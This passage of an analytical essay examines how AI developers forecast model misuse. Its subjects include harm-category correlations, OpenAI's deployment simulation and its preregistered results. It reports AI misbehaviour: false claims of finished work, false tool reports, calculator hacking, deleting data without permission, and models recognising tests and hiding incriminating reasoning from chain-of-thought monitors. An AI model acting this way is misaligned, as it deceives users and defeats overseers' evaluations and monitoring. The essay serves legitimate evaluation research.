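Bugaud then repeated the test on five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a GitHub product with its own filters. Four of the five never complied in any of the four domains with dedicated criminal laws. Compliance still averaged 16.4% for science fraud and 9.4% for surveillance. A test in a domain where almost every model scores zero can't rank the models or show which other domains they still comply in.

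### Which harms rose and fell together in ChatGPT

Prompt sets can't show whether different harms rise and fall together in real use. The best available evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who published how often four successive models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. They did not compare the categories with each other, so the last column below is calculated from their figures. For each category, it counts how often the other eight moved in the same direction when a new model replaced the old one. The maximum is 24, because there were eight other categories and three replacements.

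| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Agreements out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 14 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 14 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 14 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 11 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 10 |
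| Other sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 10 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 7 |

The rates are per 100,000 responses. Across all pairs of categories, 52 of 108 comparisons (48%) agreed, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Hate and three other categories tie for the best record, but 14 agreements out of 24 is not impressive. If each category rose or fell by coin toss, at least one would usually be on the majority side all three times, and it would average 14 or 15 agreements. Choosing hate as a bellwether because of this table would repeat the mistake of searching old election results for a county with a perfect record.

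Hate, extremism, harassment and sexual content involving minors all rose, fell and rose again, so hate agreed with the other three in all nine cases. It agreed with the remaining five categories in only five of 15. Perhaps the same changes to a model affect several kinds of abusive content at once, but the pattern could also be luck. If nine coins were each tossed three times, at least four would show the same sequence about one time in seven.

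The two wrongdoing categories are the closest to misuse because they count cases in which the model complied with requests about crimes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the hate rate more than tripled, while both wrongdoing rates fell by more than half. A developer who used the hate rate as an early sign would have wrongly expected the model to comply with more requests about crimes.

The hate rate is no better a predictor of the total. The combined rate of the other eight categories rose with every new model, from 183 to 195, then 207, then 235. Some responses may count in more than one category. With GPT-5.2, the hate rate fell by half, but the combined rate of the others still rose because the rate for other sexual content went from 53.0 to 88.7.

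Three replacements is a very small sample, and the 24 comparisons for each category are far from independent. Some changes are too small to mean anything, such as self-harm falling from 5.6 to 5.5 or graphic violence rising from 11.3 to 11.4. When only changes by a factor of at least 1.5 are counted, hate agrees in seven of ten cases and violent wrongdoing in none of seven. Across all pairs, the figure becomes 12 of 22, which is still close to chance.

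Users, topics and OpenAI's instructions to the models changed over the same period. Harassment may have increased partly because more people asked for it, so the figures can't show whether the models' own tendencies changed together. But forecasts of misuse must also account for changes in users, so a domain that predicts the others only when traffic stays the same would be of limited use.

### The case for a general safety factor

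The opposing view is that models have something like a general level of safety, which affects their behaviour in every domain. Psychologists make a similar claim about intelligence when they explain scores on different tests by one general factor. In its simplest form, the score of model $m$ in domain $d$ would be

$$s_{md} = \mu_d + \lambda_d g_m + e_{md}$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's general safety, $\mu_d$ is the average score in the domain, $\lambda_d$ is how strongly the domain reflects general safety, and $e_{md}$ is everything else. If $\lambda_d$ is large and $e_{md}$ is small in all domains, a test in any of them will rank the models correctly. But it won't predict their scores in another domain unless someone has measured that domain's $\mu_d$. This would fit Bugaud's results, where rates differed enormously between domains but the order of the models was fairly stable.

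*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for a general factor. The paper gave 10,000 ordinary user prompts from WildChat to 15 models from four developers, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. The study then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious failures such as deception or undermining human oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way.

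Sheahan and Carroll offer two interpretations and say they are unsure which is right. WildChat may pick up a broad safety signal that extends to high-stakes behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures that also appear in WildChat, such as giving in to users too easily or making things up. In that case, both would measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

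Another concern was that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias. Model age is another possible explanation, because developers fix many separate problems between releases. Newer models could therefore do better on both tests even if the two kinds of failure were unrelated.

Both rankings also combine many kinds of failure into one score, so they can't show that one domain can stand in for another. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models within single categories, the WildChat order matched the order in real use much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.57.

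### Correlations between safety benchmarks

Direct comparisons between kinds of harm give mixed results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and finds that one general factor dominates and that the harm categories correlate highly. It also cites research showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. If one mechanism produces all refusals, strengthening it should reduce compliance with harmful requests in every domain. The paper acknowledges that gaps probably remain for specific harms.

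*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that more than one factor explains how models differ on safety benchmarks. It analyzes 134 models on eight benchmarks with a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from its answers to individual questions. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, reflected how strictly a model refuses. A benchmark of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake also reflected strictness, but in the opposite direction, because strict models make that mistake more often. AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, belonged to a separate factor that had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer formed a factor almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

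These findings are compatible because MultiJail consists of harmful prompts and so mostly measures refusal, whereas the eight benchmarks also measure things like truthfulness. One refusal test may predict results on another fairly well without predicting safety in general. Even that is not guaranteed, since AdvBench and HarmBench, which both test refusal, did not group together.

The relationship looks weaker for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks. At that level, a linear prediction of one benchmark from another would explain about 5% of the variation in scores. The main pattern of variation in the scores also included both of the study's measures of general capability, and the paper does not infer an underlying safety factor from it. *Safetywashing* (2024) had already found that many safety benchmarks correlate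 highly with capability. This matters when one domain stands for others because a more capable model can be better at following safety rules and also more useful to a criminal who gets past them.

A harm category that predicts the others in English may not predict them all in another language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports tests of six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In English, attacks succeeded 22% to 29% of the time in all four harm categories, so any of the four could have stood for the others. In Pidgin, the rate was 27% in three categories but 44% for cultural stereotypes.

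Refusal rates were also more weakly related to the success of attacks in Yoruba, with a correlation of −0.41, compared with −0.84 in English. For harmful instructions, refusals fell from 52% in English to 12% in Yoruba, yet successful attacks also fell, from 27% to 12%. The models often failed to understand the Yoruba requests, so they neither refused nor helped.

Rates of different harms may also rise and fall together more often on tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues list scores in the same nine categories on difficult prompts that OpenAI collected from earlier models' failures. The extremism score was always zero. The other eight all got worse with GPT-5.1 and improved with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.4, six got worse and two improved. Counting pairs as before, test scores changed in the same direction in 72 of 84 comparisons (86%), while rates in real use did so in only 38 (45%).

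Someone who saw only the test scores would therefore have found good evidence for a general factor. One likely reason for the difference is that the test prompts stay the same from model to model while users' requests change, but this is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers replayed the same real conversations with the old and new models, the eight categories agreed in 57 of 84 comparisons (68%), more often than in live traffic but less often than on the difficult prompts. These percentages are imprecise because there were only three replacements, but a correlation between benchmarks is clearly not enough to show that harms will move together after release.

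### Training for a known test

A domain can also stop being a good stand-in when developers train specifically on it. Suppose the compliance rate for fraud requests was always twice the rate in a tested domain across several past models, because general safety training affected both. An evaluator measures 6% in the tested domain and correctly predicts 12% for fraud. The developer then trains the next model on many examples from the tested domain, which lowers compliance there to 1% but leaves fraud at 12%. The old relationship now predicts 2% for fraud, which is too low by a factor of six.

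Developers normally fix the failures that a test reveals, which makes the model safer in that domain. Even if they don't intend to deceive anyone, the test score then reflects both general safety and targeted repairs, and only general safety carries over to other domains. Lucene never had this problem, because its programmers gained nothing by making its bugs look less typical.

GPT-5.2's results show what such a failure could look like, although Williams and colleagues don't say that OpenAI trained for its tests. All eight test scores that could improve did, but three of the corresponding rates in real use rose. Failures on the difficult prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose by two thirds. For sexual content involving minors, test failures fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, but the rate in real use fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000.

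A more innocent explanation is that the test uses prompts earlier models had failed on, so a new model that fails just as often, but on different prompts, would score better. The scores also got worse with GPT-5.1, and most got worse with GPT-5.4, which steady training for the test would not produce. So this is at most a possible case of training for the test.

Keeping the prompts secret helps only partly, because a developer who knows that the test is about fraud can still train heavily on fraud. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to keep the domain itself secret or change it from time to time.

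### Choosing a stand-in before the fact

To justify a stand-in domain, an evaluator should choose it using one set of models and test it on later ones. The evaluator would first measure many domains in existing models, with the same prompts and judge throughout, and fit a formula relating each domain's score to misuse in the others. They would then publish the chosen domain and its formula before anyone had results for the next models. If the formula still predicted misuse in the other domains for those models, and especially the rates in real use, there would be some reason to trust the stand-in.

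Testing whether one domain can stand for the others would take many models. Suppose that a stand-in has a 70% chance of correctly predicting whether misuse elsewhere will rise or fall. Evaluators would need almost 40 independent predictions to distinguish this from chance with reasonable confidence. Nine categories in one release don't count as nine independent predictions, because they share the same model and users. A developer with four major releases a year would need more than nine years to collect enough predictions, so evaluators would have to pool results from several companies and accept that the relationship between domains might differ from company to company.

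The stand-in domain should also predict misuse better than simple alternatives, such as assuming that misuse rates won't change or spreading the same number of prompts across all the domains. If 1,000 prompts spread across ten domains predict misuse better than 1,000 prompts in one, the evaluator has no reason to use a stand-in unless the other domains are unusually expensive or dangerous to test.

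If domains fall into families, as the abusive categories in ChatGPT might, it would make more sense to choose one stand-in for each family than one for everything. The criticism of the software method also supports this. Krishna and Menzies's monitoring step would still apply to each stand-in, because an evaluator can only notice that a stand-in has failed by continuing to measure the domains it stands for. Even a good stand-in would therefore let evaluators test the other domains less often, but not stop testing them.

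## Forecasting misbehaviour from a sample of real conversations

Deployment simulation uses an unreleased model to replay recent real conversations. It measures every category of misbehaviour at once, so it doesn't need one domain to stand in for the others. OpenAI picks the conversations at random, so no single conversation has to be typical. Williams and colleagues also counted how often each model misbehaved after its release, so their study is probably the most direct published test of whether pre-release results predict rates after release.

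### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample: the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Regenerate: the new model writes the next response, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. Audit: an automated search goes through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
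4. Estimate: the researchers fix a grading prompt for each category and count how many responses the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. Check: after release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers conversations that people had with model $Y$, and let $r_c(X)$ be the real rate once $X$ is in use. The forecast assumes that

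$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

Each simulation covers a single response, so it leaves out how a user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The 20 categories include 11 kinds of disallowed content: the nine compared in the previous section, plus reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels only the final response in each conversation, but for the dishonesty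 categories it also reads the model's chain of thought.

### Two simpler forecasts

If behaviour changes little from one model to the next, almost any sensible forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One, the previous-rate baseline, predicts that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor. It needs only the monitoring that a developer should already be doing, but it can never predict a rise or fall, and it gives no useful forecast for a behaviour that has not appeared before.

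The other rival uses the difficult prompts that OpenAI chose from earlier models' failures. A model might fail on 5% of these prompts and on 0.02% of ordinary traffic, so the researchers needed a way to convert one rate into the other. For each category they fitted a line

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on the chosen prompts and $q$ is the real rate. They fitted it to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test score to get a forecast. Two parameters from three data points make a fragile formula, and a developer with a longer history of comparable scores might do better with the same prompts. This rival exists for only nine of the 20 categories.

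### Predicting rises and falls

To forecast whether the rate of each category of misbehaviour would rise or fall, the researchers had the old and new models answer the same recorded conversations and compared the results. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of them, and the chosen prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the chosen prompts seven times. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

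The gap between 12 and seven comes from only two categories. For violent wrongdoing, the chosen prompts gave the wrong direction of change twice. For extremism, all four models passed every test prompt, and the researchers counted the three resulting ties as misses. This is reasonable, because a tie doesn't give a developer the prediction they need. But the ties show that the extremism prompts had become too easy, which is a different fault from giving the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation leads by nine to seven on the ten larger changes, and by only 17 to 16 on all 24. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the extremism prompts, so they did not stay too easy.

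Nobody knows before a release which real rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer can't use the 12 out of 13 result to judge how far to trust a new forecast. A more useful measure would be how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. In the published figures, which are rounded, the two simulations differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of those 12. That is a good record, although the predicted size of the change was often wrong. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe responses about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

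### One forecast from start to finish

GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 real responses. When it answered a sample of its own recorded conversations again, the simulated rate was 14.3 per 100,000, which was a little low. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from the same period, the simulated rate was 25.1, so the simulation predicted a rise.

The previous-rate baseline predicted 17.9, which differs slightly from 17.8 because the researchers add half a case to each count so that no rate is exactly zero. On the chosen prompts, failures rose from 2.1% to 5.7%, which also pointed to an increase. But those scores had barely tracked the real rate before. GPT-5 had failed 11.7% of the prompts and had a real rate of 11.4, while GPT-5.2 had failed only 2.1% but had a higher real rate. The fitted line was therefore almost flat and predicted 18.6.

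The real rate for GPT-5.4 turned out to be 39.0. The study measures such misses by multiplicative error, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. For the simulation this was

$$\frac{39.0}{25.1} \approx 1.6$$

compared with 2.2 for the previous-rate baseline and 2.1 for the chosen prompts. All three forecasts were too low, but the simulation came closest.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 proves little

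Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, from 20 categories and three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because rates vary so much between categories. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and produced extremist content in fewer than five. A forecaster who knows only that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare will get a high correlation, even without being able to tell similar rates apart.

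For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes. The previous-rate baseline, which forecasts no change from the previous model, gives 0.87.

Individual errors are more informative. The table gives all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 responses. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Category | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation's forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) | Simulation's error | Previous-rate error |
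|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| False reports about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
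| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Claims of real-life experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
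| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Reinforced delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Both methods have a median error of about 1.5. Of the 20 categories, the simulation was within a factor of two for 15 and the previous-rate baseline for 13. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11.

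The simulation's worst failure was calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The simulation implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the behaviour became three times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. An occasional error this large does more damage than its share of the average error suggests, because a developer who sees a forecast of 1.7 might conclude that the problem has almost gone away.

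Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence for the audit in step three. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The researchers ran this check afterwards, already knowing that the behaviour existed, and they describe it as limited evidence from one fairly common problem.

### The formal comparison

For their main test, the researchers used a score that gives more weight to common behaviours. If a forecast is $p$ and the grader flags a share $q$ of the real responses, the loss is

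$$L(p) = -\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

A lower loss is better, and the loss is lowest when the forecast $p$ equals $q$. They averaged the difference in loss between two methods over all categories. Then they calculated how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would occur if the sign of each category's difference were random.

The simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline. Its average loss was slightly higher, and the p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the signs of the differences were assigned at random, the result would look at least this good for the simulation about two thirds of the time. The researchers report that this does not support their main hypothesis. They attribute the result partly to many rates hardly changing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than the baseline in eight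 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine.

Three categories largely determined the total. The simulation's loss, multiplied by 100,000, was 99.6 higher than the baseline's for invented facts, 57.0 higher for calculator hacking and 97.4 lower for false reports about tools. Summed over all 20 categories, it was 64.6 higher. Removing invented facts would reverse the result, but removing false reports about tools would greatly widen the baseline's lead. One release with 20 categories is too little data to determine which method is generally better at forecasting levels.

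The simulation had a lower loss than the chosen prompts in six of nine categories. The p-value was 0.047, because 24 of the 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. The chosen prompts failed badly in a few places. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the true rate was 11.4. A perfect score on a small set of hard prompts doesn't show how far above zero the real rate is. For extremism, the line predicted 0.1 per 100,000, and the true rate was 4.6.

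### What the researchers committed to in advance

Preregistration means filing predictions and methods of analysis in a dated public record before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the best one, or from choosing a predictor after the outcome is known. Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the 20 categories, the scoring rule and the measurement period, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release.

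The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the second set of forecasts was blind to the results, but it was not made entirely before the release.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the chosen prompts look like worse predictors than they were. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse. The study gives the results for every stage:

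| Forecasts | p-value against the previous-rate baseline | p-value against the chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed after release but before outcomes, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, so they were probably not looking for a better result. They still say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they changed the analysis after seeing the data. The forecasts they made before release did not clearly beat either rival. OpenAI's public summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention that the team replaced them in April.

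The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, because the researchers ran those simulations after the models had been in use for months. Outcomes were therefore already available for two thirds of the 60 pairs behind the correlation of 0.91 and for two thirds of the 27 directional cases.

### From misbehaviour to misuse

Most of the 20 categories have little to do with misuse, but the simulation's record is better on the two wrongdoing categories, which come closest to it:

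| Release | Category | Previous rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 6.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

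The simulation came closer than the previous-rate baseline in five of the six cases, and both blind forecasts, for GPT-5.4, were nearly exact. In the sixth case, the simulation predicted that compliance with requests about violence would fall to less than a third of its previous level, but compliance rose. Six cases are few, and preregistration exists to prevent picking out two categories afterwards, as was done here. But anyone interested in misuse would have picked these categories beforehand.

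Harmful requests appear in the sample about as often as they did in recent traffic, so the simulation forecasts attempts and compliance together. It estimates the product $a_d \times c_d$ from the earlier formula directly, without a separate guess at the attempt rate. The estimate holds only while people keep making similar requests.

The sample also leaves out much of the traffic in which serious misuse might occur. It excludes the API, which other companies use to build products on the models, as well as business accounts, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has told OpenAI not to use their data to improve models. Someone planning a fraud could easily prefer a temporary chat or the API. The study can't show whether misuse is more common there, and its authors claim only to describe the filtered traffic.

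The graders are also models, and the study compares their labels in the simulation with their labels after release. If a grader missed half of all harmful responses in both settings, it might flag 10 per 100,000 each time, and the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was 20. The researchers had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but a grader's errors can still affect one model more than another. OpenAI suspected this when its simulation showed GPT-5.5 inventing more facts than GPT-5.4. The software that removes personal details from conversations may have caused more false alarms for one model than for the other.

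OpenAI also developed the method, trained the models, supplied the graders and held the data. Its researchers published results that disappointed them, which counts in their favour, but outsiders cannot verify the outcomes. Outsiders can run a similar simulation on public conversations, such as those in WildChat, but they would still need OpenAI to tell them the real rates of misbehaviour.

### Tests that models recognise

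A test can mislead even when its prompts cover the right topics in the right proportions, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI reports that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 using real traffic, simulated traffic and traditional tests. The traditional tests included coding tasks, a mathematics competition, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classed it as a test or not. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

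The detector's reasoning suggests that it recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. They found metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, in 62% to 76% of responses in the tests and 0.12% in real traffic. The simulated rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

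Simulated traffic scored slightly lower than real traffic on the detector. A participant in an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues suggested that this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less in simulations that don't imitate tools.

These figures show that GPT-5.2 can tell traditional tests from real use, but they don't show that it behaved differently because of this. The detector answered a direct question about a finished transcript, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Recognising a test may also be harmless, since a model that knows it is sitting a mathematics competition still has to solve the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons about the hidden checks in a coding task when the evaluation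 actually tests whether it can write in capitals. Such reasoning may not affect that result, but it could undermine a test of programming.

Williams and colleagues used monitors to rate how much evaluation awareness influenced each decision, and the ratings were higher in the alignment tests than in simulated traffic. These ratings rely on the model's stated reasons, which may be incomplete. A better test would give the model the same harmful request with and without signs of an evaluation and compare how often it complies. When OpenAI trained its model o3 to avoid covert actions, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have contributed.

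Evaluation awareness is also unlikely to explain why forecasts from the chosen prompts were poor, because those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. The study therefore supports two separate criticisms of conventional tests, that their prompts are unrepresentative and that models recognise them as tests. It compared forecasts with outcomes only for the first criticism.

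Finding little awareness in a model's written reasoning may also become less reassuring. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss awareness in such a model, and the graders for dishonesty depend on the same text.

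### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but it does not yet have a track record that outsiders can score. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5, without the product's other safeguards, would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 responses. It called the method experimental and admitted some estimates had significant biases.

By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future. Its new estimate for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of April's figure for GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models in the July simulation. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, so comparing the two cards directly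 would be misleading.

The July card reports how well the simulation reproduces the behaviour of a model already in use. When GPT-5.5 answered its own recorded conversations again, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. These errors are smaller than some in the original study, but they aren't forecast errors, because both sides of the comparison used the same model and conversations. For its forecasts about Sol, the card compares two simulations, as the original study did to predict the direction of change. It predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and harmful mental health responses falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

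OpenAI has also extended the method to agents that write code for its own staff. An unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model invents plausible results for each command. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. In the July version, the simulated continuation was picked 42% of the time.

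This simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would show more behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. This is a modest success for the method in a setting far from ordinary chat. In September, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

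## When the mix of users and uses changes

Deployment simulation replays recent conversations, so its forecasts depend on people continuing to make roughly the same requests. Even a correctly drawn random sample of January's conversations may not represent June's traffic, because by then the product may have attracted different users and existing users may have found new uses for it.

In the invented example with three domains, fraud made up 100 of every 100,000 requests and the model fulfilled 30% of them. Suppose that fraud attempts double to 200 per 100,000 while the model and the other two domains stay the same. The misuse rate becomes

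$$10 \times 0.02 + 200 \times 0.30 + 200 \times 0.05 = 70.2$$

It was 40.2 before. All three compliance rates are still correct, but a forecast based on the old mix is too low by a factor of 1.7.

### Reweighting with a known mix

An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct the forecast by reweighting. Let $x$ be a kind of request, and let $p_{\text{early}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{later}}(x)$ be its shares of all requests in the two periods. Each early result gets the weight

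$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{later}}(x)}{p_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

If $y$ is 1 when a request ends in misuse and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[y] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{early}}[w(x)\,y]$$

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives this identity in a more general form. The identity holds because multiplying each early share by its weight cancels $p_{\text{early}}$ and leaves the later share. In the example, fraud has a weight of 2 and the other two harmful domains each have a weight of 1. An early sample of 100,000 requests would contain, on average, 0.2 misuses in the tested domain, 30 in fraud and 10 in harassment. Counting each fraud case twice gives 0.2 + 60 + 10, or 70.2 per 100,000, the true later rate.

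Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the response to each input does not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira (2000) with the formulation.

The later shares are hard to know. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) describes a realistic case in which the analyst has early inputs with their outcomes and a sample of later inputs without outcomes. Before a release, a developer doesn't even have the later inputs, but it can still calculate the misuse rate for several plausible mixes. If fraud attempts could end up anywhere between 50 and 400 per 100,000, the misuse rate in the example would be between 25.2 and 130.2. A single figure of 40.2 would leave out this uncertainty.

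### Two ways for reweighting to fail

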